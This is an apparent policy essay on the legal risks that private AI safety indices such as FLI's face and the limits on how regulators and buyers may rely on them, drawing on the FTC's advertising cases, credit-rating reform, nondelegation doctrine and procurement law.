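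The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the FTC's demand for NewsGuard's records clearly fails this test. The test seems to fit the Omnicom order better, since it restricted a customer directly. The FTC's best reply is that Omnicom agreed to the order, which covers any similar service without naming NewsGuard. But a company waiting for approval of a large merger has little reason to defend a supplier's free speech. If the D.C. Circuit decides that NewsGuard cannot show enough harm from such an order, an agency could use the same method against other raters.

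A publisher may win on principle and still recover no damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### When buyers adopt the same floor

The FTC's case against the advertising agencies uses Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone may generally refuse to buy from any seller, but the law is much stricter when competitors agree to refuse together.

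According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026), which eight states joined, advertising agencies used to compete on how well they kept clients' advertisements away from harmful websites. From 2018 they used two trade groups to define a common "Brand Safety Floor", below which a site was unfit for any advertising. The floor began with uncontroversial categories such as piracy, and in 2022 the agencies added misinformation. The FTC argues that a client who wanted a different standard could no longer get one by switching agencies, and that conservative sites lost income. Six agency groups handled about $81 billion of American advertising in 2023, or 52% of the total.

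Statements from the agencies' side helped the FTC. For example, a trade association executive had said that on safety, agencies "have to put competition aside". But the defendants settled on the day the FTC sued, without admitting anything, so no court tested the theory. A month earlier, X had lost its own suit over a similar alleged boycott. NewsGuard was not a defendant, although the FTC named it as one of the groups that had pressed the industry to cut off certain publishers. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for such tools.

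The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) covers WPP's media business for ten years. It bars the company from relying on ratings of publishers' viewpoints or journalistic standards, even when it acts alone. The company may use a list based on such ratings only if an advertiser expressly asks for it, and may not offer that list to another client. This remedy goes further than the FTC's theory requires. If the problem was that agencies had stopped competing on safety, the FTC could have let each one choose its own rater. In June 2026 the FTC sued and settled with Havas, the last of the six groups.

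These orders cover advertising on news and other media, so they don't affect AI safety ratings, but the theory behind them could. *FTC focus ad deal signals viewpoint suppression is a risk*, by the law firm Proskauer, warns that the same pattern exists in insurance and technology, wherever competitors agree on an ethical standard that shuts some businesses out.

Suppose the largest American banks agreed to buy AI only from companies with at least a C+ in FLI's index. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic would qualify. OpenAI, which missed a C+ by 0.02, could sue the banks for triple damages, and the banks would have to justify the cut-off. OpenAI would have a much weaker case if each bank had read the index and set its own minimum, even if several had chosen the same grade.

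Safety standards are not automatically illegal when competitors write them together. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition and consider who controlled the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law. A safety floor would be open to the same objection if the highest-rated AI developers helped set it.

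Insurers have more room to act together, because federal law leaves most of their business to state regulators, but that exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court held that insurers who jointly refuse to offer a particular kind of cover are not necessarily boycotting, while insurers who refuse unrelated business to force a customer to accept their terms are. On that reasoning, an agreement to sell AI liability cover only to developers with at least a C might keep the federal exemption, though state law could still forbid it. An agreement to deny a developer fire insurance for its offices until its grade improved would look like a boycott.

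A rating body can tell the public, and each buyer separately, that a D is not good enough. It should not collect promises from competing buyers or host a meeting where they agree on a minimum grade. FLI has particular reason to be careful because it campaigns as well as issuing ratings. Its indicator on the Superintelligence Statement would also make it easier for an unfriendly official to describe the grades as a test of political opinion.

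### S&P and the downgrade

In February 2013, eighteen months after S&P had downgraded the United States, the Justice Department sued it for fraud and demanded $5 billion. The government alleged that between 2004 and 2007 S&P had skewed its mortgage ratings to win business from banks, while promising investors that the ratings were objective and independent. S&P replied that such promises were "puffery", advertising talk that nobody takes literally, but the judge refused to dismiss the case.

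S&P also argued that the government was punishing it for the downgrade. Harold McGraw, who chaired its parent company, swore that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had called him days after the downgrade and warned that the government would respond. Geithner's spokeswoman denied this. The judge allowed S&P to look for evidence of retaliation in some of the government's files.

S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, shared among the federal government, 19 states and Washington, D.C. It withdrew the retaliation claim and acknowledged that the government's documents did not support it. S&P had reason to accept that wording as part of a deal, so the acknowledgment does not settle whether the lawsuit was retaliation. The timing is better evidence that it was not, because the Justice Department had opened its investigation in 2009, two years before the downgrade. Moody's, which had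 left the government's AAA rating in place in 2011, also later paid almost $864 million over similar mortgage ratings.

A government that resents a rater may still have a good case against it. S&P's legal trouble arose from its own conduct and its staff's messages, including one analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A rater that calls itself independent should be able to prove it from its files, since investigators will ask for them.

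### How pressure ended Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank, and some set targets for improving it. The Bank depended on the same governments for its capital and also sold advice to some of them.

In 2017 China was about to fall from 78th to 85th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking while the Bank was trying to agree a capital increase with its members. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank later hired to investigate, found that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the ranking team to reconsider. Staff changed some of China's data, and China stayed 78th. Two years later a manager had staff alter data so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved economies.

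The Bank paused *Doing Business* in 2020 and ended it in September 2021, the day after WilmerHale finished its report. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in the job. In 2024 the Bank launched a replacement, *Business Ready*, with published data that outsiders can use to recalculate the results.

This attack required only superiors who wanted something from a rated government, not a lawsuit or subpoena, and nobody outside could see it while it was happening. A safety rater that took a government grant, or hoped to become an official verifier, could face the same pressure from its own director. Its log of changes should cover requests from its own managers as well as from rated companies, and someone outside the organisation should be able to read it. Raters could also be threatened with losing official recognition,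 a risk they avoid if they never apply for it.

### Visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites for advertisers; and two leaders of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. The FTC had already demanded records from Melford's group.

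Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he risked deportation and separation from his family. He sued, and within two days of the announcement a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. People abroad have much weaker protection. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, because the government had given a legitimate reason and courts would not review it further.

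A visa ban can keep a rater's director from meeting American developers, testifying to Congress or visiting donors, though the rater can still publish. It shows employees who hold visas that they could be targeted too. SaferAI, which is based in Paris, would be more exposed than a rater whose senior staff are all American citizens.

### AI safety indices so far

No government is known to have formally contested an AI safety index. None appears to have sued over one, demanded its publisher's records or banned its use. CAISI's tests of Chinese models were not a response to any private grade. FLI received a subpoena in 2025, but it came from OpenAI.

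One likely reason is that few officials have used the grades. NewsGuard attracted attention because its scores affected where advertisers spent money. An index that helped decide which AI companies won large contracts would give those companies a reason to lobby against it, as Newsmax lobbied against NewsGuard. FLI's grades also touch on national interests. The three companies it failed are American, Chinese and French, and its evidence now covers military uses of AI.

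### Precautions

Before any investigation begins, a rater should set a retention period for each kind of record and follow it. It should keep the evidence behind each grade and delete personal data and old drafts on schedule, but stop deleting once it expects an investigation or lawsuit. Staff should write every message as if an opponent will read it aloud, because the FTC built much of its advertising case on ordinary emails and presentation slides.

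Raters should keep journalistic work separate from sales and list each document they withhold, with the reason. Ferguson rejected NewsGuard's claim to a journalist's privilege partly because it had not listed the documents it was withholding, and partly because it licensed its ratings to paying customers under private contracts. FLI's index is free, so it would be easier to defend on the licensing point.

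A rater should also choose a lawyer before it needs one. The FTC normally allows no more than 20 days to challenge a demand, though its staff can extend the deadline, as they did for NewsGuard. In that time the rater has to decide what it would go to court to protect, such as confidential sources, customers' names or reviewers' individual grades. Cooperation can narrow a demand, but a court can't undo the disclosure of material the agency has already read. Media Matters' quick lawsuit worked better than NewsGuard's long negotiation, though Media Matters also had stronger evidence and earlier court victories. Nonprofit lawyers helped both organizations, and a small rater could arrange similar help in advance.

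A rater needs income from sources that no single official can pressure at once. NewsGuard could sell to six large advertising groups, but all six came under FTC orders within about nine months. A rater funded by five technology investors, or by five agencies of the same government, has a similar problem. Funding from several foundations, some of them abroad, would be safer, along with enough reserves to pay for a year of legal work.

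A rater's location affects which courts will hear a dispute. Media Matters is based in Washington, where it could challenge the Texas attorney general before judges who took its retaliation claim seriously. A rater can also keep copies of its published work in a second country and authorise someone there to continue publishing. A foreign office may expose the rater to stricter defamation law, so a small body may do better with a partner organisation that can republish the index.

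## How far a regulator may rely on a private rating

Officials can also get into legal trouble by relying too heavily on a rating. They may consult any index, but the more a decision depends on a private rating, the more carefully they must show that a public body made the decision and that the company had a fair chance to contest the evidence.

| Use, from least to most legal weight | Example | What the official must check | How the company could overturn the result |
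|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | An inspector reads FLI's evidence on Meta before a meeting | The cut-off date, and whether the reading belongs in the file | Normally it can't, unless a later decision secretly rests on the index |
| Reason to open an inquiry | A state attorney general writes to xAI after its F | Which legal duty the facts behind the grade concern | Object to the demand for documents, or prove retaliation |
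| Evidence in a decision | An agency cites the index when it fines a developer | The original sources and the company's reply | Show that the agency withheld evidence or ignored criticism of it |
| Presumption | A law treats a B as proof of reasonable care unless somebody proves otherwise | Whether the legislature approved this, and whether good grades go with careful conduct | Show that the two are unconnected, or that nobody could realistically rebut it |
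| Condition of approval or purchase | No contract for a developer below a C | Whether officials can depart from the grade and accept other proof | Show that the rater makes the decision, or that the agency doesn't need the requirement |

An official can read an index without harm but should record having done so. When a company challenges a federal decision, the court reviews the material the agency considered. If the index turns up only in someone's emails, it will look like a hidden reason for the decision.

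A regulator needs little justification to open an inquiry. In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a company could not challenge an FTC complaint in court before the agency had reached a final decision. Retaliation is the main exception, as the Media Matters case showed.

A low grade is a poor reason to give for an inquiry, because no law requires a company to get a good one, but the facts behind the grade may show a breach. The Future of Life Institute lists the relevant provisions of SB 53 and of the New York and Illinois laws next to its evidence. A California official who sees a D for safety frameworks can therefore look up the specific duty to publish a framework and ask the company about it.

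SB 53 suits this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as relying on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Unlike FLI, the state does not have to assume that company reports are truthful.

Presumptions need much better evidence. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that presumed a miner's lung disease came from the mines if he had worked in them for ten years. The Court required a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one. Doctors could show that connection for coal dust, but nobody has yet shown that developers with better safety grades cause fewer accidents.

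### Who has the final say

The US government may not hand its power to private parties. Congress once let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let businesses regulate their competitors. Congress later set up boards of producers that could only propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that scheme in 1940 (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026).

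*FCC v. Consumers' Research* applied the same distinction to telephone subsidies. American phone companies pay into a fund that supports service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and revenue each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate that companies pay. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Supreme Court (2025) found it enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". It added that frequent approval proves little, because the FCC and the nonprofit may settle their differences privately beforehand.

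This helps an agency that wants to use a rating, but the FCC has control over the nonprofit that no agency has over FLI. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy and reconsiders its decisions from scratch when someone complains. An index under that kind of government control would be less useful as an independent opinion. An agency that uses FLI's grades therefore has to show that it controls what happens to a company after the company is graded.

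In 2020, Congress authorised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule-writing power in 2022 because the FTC could not reject a rule it thought unwise. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules, and the court upheld the rule-writing power. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that the Authority's rules still bind everyone until the FTC chooses to act.

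The courts disagree about enforcement. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue people without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine afterwards, but the fine normally takes effect at once, and someone who settles may never get a review. The FTC has no say over the lawsuits. Duncan compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers while the mayor reviews the fines later.

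The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law in December 2025, writing that the Authority "lacks the final say", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). It reasoned that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before any enforcement action. Duncan thinks such a rule would rewrite the statute. The losing parties in both cases had petitions pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

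An official can use these cases to compare three possible rules about an F in FLI's index:

- "The agency shall suspend any developer with an F." FLI makes the decision, so the rule would fail in any of these courts.
- "An F suspends the developer unless the agency lifts the suspension within 30 days." The Fifth Circuit would probably strike this down, because the penalty comes before the agency has considered anything. The Sixth Circuit might accept it if the agency could block a suspension in advance.
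- "When a developer gets an F, the agency shall review its conduct and may suspend it, giving reasons." The private delegation doctrine should not be a problem here, even if the agency ends up suspending every developer that fails.

The statutes that give federal agencies their powers also limit how far those agencies may rely on private ratings. In *US Telecom v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency cannot delegate its decisions to an outside body without evidence that Congress authorized it. The agency may ask outsiders for facts or advice, and it may require an outside body's approval as a reasonable condition of granting its own. An agency that bars developers because of their FLI grades would have to explain how grades that partly reflect whistleblowing policies and military contracts relate to the decision Congress assigned to it.

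Much American AI law comes from the states, which have their own rules on delegating power to private bodies. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for boll weevil eradication. Under its test, courts consider, among other things, whether a public body can review the private party's actions, whether the people affected have a voice, and whether the private party has a financial interest in the outcome. The last factor would be difficult for a state that relied on an assessor paid by the company it assessed.

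### The agency's file

An agency that rubber-stamps a private rating can lose in court even if it keeps the final say and does not breach the constitutional rule on delegation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside "arbitrary" decisions, and they expect an agency to examine the evidence and explain how it led to the result.

A federal agency that writes a rule must also publish the important studies behind it in time for people to criticise them. The D.C. Circuit established this duty in *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), after the Environmental Protection Agency set emission limits for cement plants without disclosing its test methods in time. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued in 2008 that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act barely supports the duty. He now sits on the Supreme Court, so the duty may not last, but agencies have to follow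 it for now.

A case about window blinds shows what happens when an agency fails to do so. In 2022, the Consumer Product Safety Commission all but banned cords on custom-made blinds because young children can strangle themselves on them. Pan (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit, threw out the rule because the Commission had withheld accident data it relied on. The Commission said it was protecting privacy, according to Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023). It had also failed to explain why it believed one outside opinion, as Justia's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023) notes.

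An agency that based a rule on FLI's grades would have the same difficulty. It could publish FLI's evidence sheets, but not the reviewers' individual grades, which FLI keeps confidential, or the weight each reviewer gave to each indicator, because FLI set no fixed weights. If OpenAI asked in its comments why it got a C and not a C+, the agency could not answer. If Google pointed out that its score of zero for social bias was almost certainly a missing result, the agency would have to correct the score and explain whether the grade still stood, and it could not just reply that the panel had considered it.

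The agency can avoid most of this by relying on the facts in the sheets. It can open OpenAI's system card, confirm that staff were using the model widely before outside testing ended, and decide for itself whether that matters. FLI's work then saves the agency time without requiring it to defend the grade.

Decisions about a single company follow a similar principle. In *Ohio Bell v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), a state regulator ordered a telephone company to refund customers after adjusting the company's valuation with price trends the regulator had looked up itself, and it refused to show the company its sources. The Supreme Court held that this denied the company a fair hearing. A regulator that cites an index should therefore send the company the edition it used, the relevant pages and any private correspondence with the rater, and wait for a reply before it decides.

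### A rating in the courtroom

Judges in ordinary lawsuits apply stricter rules of evidence than agencies do. Suppose a family sues over a chatbot's dangerous advice and wants to show the jury that a private rater gave the developer a D. The grade is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as true, and the grade alone gives the developer nobody to cross-examine. American law makes an exception for market reports and similar compilations that a trade relies on, but this exception suits price lists better than judgements of quality.

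The family's lawyers could call an expert who uses the index. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's method is reliable. They may ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it goes wrong and what standards control its use. FLI's grades would do badly because nobody outside FLI knows how closely the reviewers agreed. SaferAI's written scales and the double scoring on Stanford's index would do better, though neither shows that a higher score means less harm. An expert would be wiser to rely on the documents behind the grade.

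A rating is more useful for proving that a company had a warning. If lawyers offer a statement only to show that the company had heard it, the statement is not hearsay, because its truth does not matter. OpenAI answered FLI's survey, so it could hardly claim not to know about the index. FLI then criticised OpenAI for letting staff use a model widely before evaluating the risks. If that practice later caused harm, the criticism could help show that OpenAI knew about the danger and carried on.

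Official test results reach a jury more easily than private ratings. In civil cases, the hearsay rule does not exclude findings from a legally authorised investigation unless something about them seems untrustworthy. CAISI's results on DeepSeek could therefore be admissible even though FLI's F was not. California's SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive, and has no such provision for an index.

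Agencies can consider evidence that a court would exclude. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court let the government deny a man disability benefits based on written reports from doctors who had not testified, partly because he could have subpoenaed them and did not. If an agency refused a company's request to question FLI's reviewers, the company would have a good argument that the ruling did not apply.

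### Delegation and hearings in the EU

The EU's rule on delegation comes from a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill under the scheme. The Court annulled the demand for payment. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined tasks if it can supervise how they are carried out, but not a wide discretion to make policy. The institution also cannot avoid its duty to give reasons by passing the work to a body that has no such duty.

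FLI's reviewers decide for themselves what matters most within each domain, and *Meroni* forbids an institution to delegate that sort of discretion. The European Commission could use their findings but could not rely on a grade alone to decide whether a developer had reduced its risks enough.

The right to be heard is likely to matter more often. In 1991 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to let the Technical University of Munich import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had followed a group of experts, as it always did, but the experts did not know enough about the subject, the university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission did not properly explain its decision. An official who adopted an FLI grade could repeat all three mistakes, since FLI's reviewers do not hear from the companies and do not all specialise in every domain.

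EU judges may also look beyond who formally made a decision to who made it in practice. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice ruled that the score counted as the decision if lenders drew heavily on it. The case concerned a data-protection right that individuals have but companies do not, but its reasoning is much stricter than the American test, under which a government agency's approval counts however readily the agency gives it.

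English courts take a similar approach. In *Lavender v. Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister had refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

### What happened when credit ratings became law

American regulators have already tried making private grades legally binding. Bank supervisors began using bond ratings in the 1930s. The SEC took a bigger step in 1975, when it let stockbrokers hold less capital against possible losses on bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term it did not define. Its staff accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch and decided later applications by letter. They accepted only a few more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the number to three again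 by the end of 2000.

Other rules also used ratings to determine which bonds money market funds could buy, which companies could sell debt with less paperwork and how much capital insurers needed. In 1999 the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the rating agencies were now selling a "regulatory license", so borrowers would pay for a good rating even if investors learned nothing from it.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010) studied the effects of the SEC's 2003 recognition of DBRS, a Canadian agency that had been rating American companies for years. After recognition, borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS had rated more highly than its rivals had, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference. Recognition gave DBRS no new information about these companies, so the most likely explanation is that its ratings now counted in law.

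Legal thresholds also made downgrades more damaging. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011) studied insurers whose capital rules penalised them for holding bonds below investment grade. Insurers with the least spare capital were most likely to sell after a downgrade, and prices fell too far before recovering. Similarly, if a rule excluded AI developers rated below a C, customers would hurry to replace a supplier that fell below the threshold, even if it had changed very little.

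The credit rating agencies' mistakes therefore spread through the whole financial system. The agencies rated Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. When they gave AAA ratings to weak mortgage securities, the rules rewarded banks and insurers for buying them.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to find its rules that relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with its own standard of creditworthiness. Agencies had a year for the review, but replacing the ratings took much longer. From 2013, national banks had to determine for themselves that a bond's issuer had "adequate capacity" to pay. They could still consult ratings, but not rely on them alone. The SEC removed ratings from one of its last affected rules only in 2023.

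Another part of the Act made rating agencies potentially liable for ratings quoted in a prospectus. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and sales of new securities whose prospectuses had to quote one briefly stopped until the SEC dropped the requirement. Raters that have been willing to let their ratings influence the law may not accept liability for them.

The evidence on the reforms is mixed. Section 939A does not cover US state insurance regulators, but they replaced ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from two investment firms. Becker and Opp (2013) found that the estimates predicted losses well, but that the new system also cut insurers' required capital, leaving little protection against a bad year. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after Dodd-Frank the agencies gave lower corporate ratings and issued more false warnings, which suggests that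 they were protecting themselves. The effect of section 939A is hard to separate from the effects of the new liability and the crisis. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issue more than 90% of all ratings.

The EU took a softer approach. Since 2013, banks, insurers and funds have had to make their own credit assessments and may not "solely or mechanistically" rely on credit ratings. The law also set a goal of removing ratings from EU financial rules by 2020 if suitable alternatives existed. The Commission did not find any, and EU bank capital rules still use ratings.

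Credit ratings were hard to remove from financial regulation, even though regulators could check them against decades of defaults and bond prices. AI safety grades have no comparable record, so a regulator that wrote them into law would find it harder to tell when they were wrong and harder to replace them.

### Requiring a C

Suppose a US federal agency is buying an AI model for its staff, and its contracting officer requires the developer to have "a C or better on the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index". Only Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) would qualify. A C starts at 2.0, so Google DeepMind would pass by 0.01 points.

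If the contracting officer requires at least a C+ from FLI, only Anthropic qualifies, and it can charge what it likes. OpenAI would also have qualified on the Winter 2025 grades, and it could attribute the change to FLI's new panel, new indicators and rounding rule. The agency could not show that OpenAI had become a riskier supplier.

OpenAI's best argument would be that it lost a government contract because it would not endorse the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. If the reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators evenly and gave OpenAI nothing for the one on endorsing the statement, removing that indicator would raise OpenAI's overall score by about 0.05 to 2.33, which is a C+. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a condition that made American groups adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive money for fighting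 HIV. The Court has also protected contractors from losing government work over their political speech. A private company that set the same minimum on its own would face no such constitutional claim.

Companies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not grade have the even simpler complaint that they could not bid. They include IBM, which came top of Stanford's transparency index, and Amazon. FLI chose its nine companies mainly from a public leaderboard of model capabilities on 11 April 2026, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its published method has no procedure for a company to ask for a grade.

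Any of these companies could protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), normally before the deadline for bids. The agency would then have to show that it reasonably needs the requirement. The GAO has long objected to tenders that demand one private laboratory's approval and accept no equivalent. When federal law lets an agency make bidders prove their quality in advance, it generally requires a written justification, a clear description of the test and a prompt chance to pass it, which a company would not have if it had to wait six months for a charity to publish its next index.

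A European buyer would probably lose too. EU procurement law allows a public buyer to ask for a label only if its criteria are objectively verifiable and relate to the purchase, and the buyer must accept equivalent proof. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands because the province of North Holland had named two private labels, for fair-trade and organic products, in a tender for coffee machines instead of listing the underlying criteria. Much of FLI's index concerns a company's general conduct, such as its military contracts, which has little to do with a specific purchase such as a chatbot for a tax office.

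### A rule that should survive

The contracting officer wants a supplier that tests its models properly and admits when something goes wrong. The tender can ask for that directly:

1. **Name the practices.** The developer must have had outsiders test the version it is selling, must publish a safety framework that covers it, and must tell the agency about serious incidents within a fixed time. The agency explains in writing why it needs each one.
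2. **Accept any good proof.** A bidder may use its own records, an independent audit or the evidence sheets from the Summer 2026 index. IBM can now bid, and the agency has fixed the edition, so FLI cannot change the requirement by changing its method.
3. **Give the letter grade no points.** A poor mark in a relevant domain tells officials what to ask about. They ignore the indicators on endorsing FLI's statement and answering its survey.
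4. **Let the bidder answer.** The agency sends it any damaging evidence and allows ten working days for a reply.
5. **Make an official decide.** The official checks the main facts against the original documents, responds to the bidder's points and signs the reasons. A colleague who took no part hears any complaint.
6. **Plan for new models.** The supplier must report a major change, and the agency then looks again at the evidence the change affects. The contract states in advance when the agency may suspend use.

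Under this rule, Google DeepMind's eligibility would no longer depend on a hundredth of a point. OpenAI would have to explain why its staff were using a model widely before outside testers had finished, and that explanation would be more useful to the agency than knowing OpenAI got a C. Mistral could qualify despite its F if it could prove that it follows the practices on the list. A losing bidder could still protest, but it would have to challenge the agency's reasons rather than FLI's arithmetic.

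The drawback is that a small town cannot do the work of assessing an AI developer and will be tempted to go back to the letter grade. A central office could do the assessment once for everybody. The US government already does something like this for cloud computing through its FedRAMP programme, in which private assessors test a service's security and federal officials decide whether to authorise it.

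Brundage and colleagues want governments to put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defence. They also want large AI suppliers to prove that their insurance explicitly covers AI risks. An audit can check claims that FLI has to take on trust. But if every agency required an audit now, the shortage of auditors would keep out most of the smaller bidders, so agencies should start with the riskiest uses and accept other proof for the rest.

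Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests a condition that would not depend on a private grade. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, testing and known dangers. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they did not check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a worker may legally work. If the government found a serious danger, it could quickly cut off sales by suspending the registration. Registration would not require a model to meet any safety standard, so a buyer who wanted a safe model would still need evidence like FLI's.
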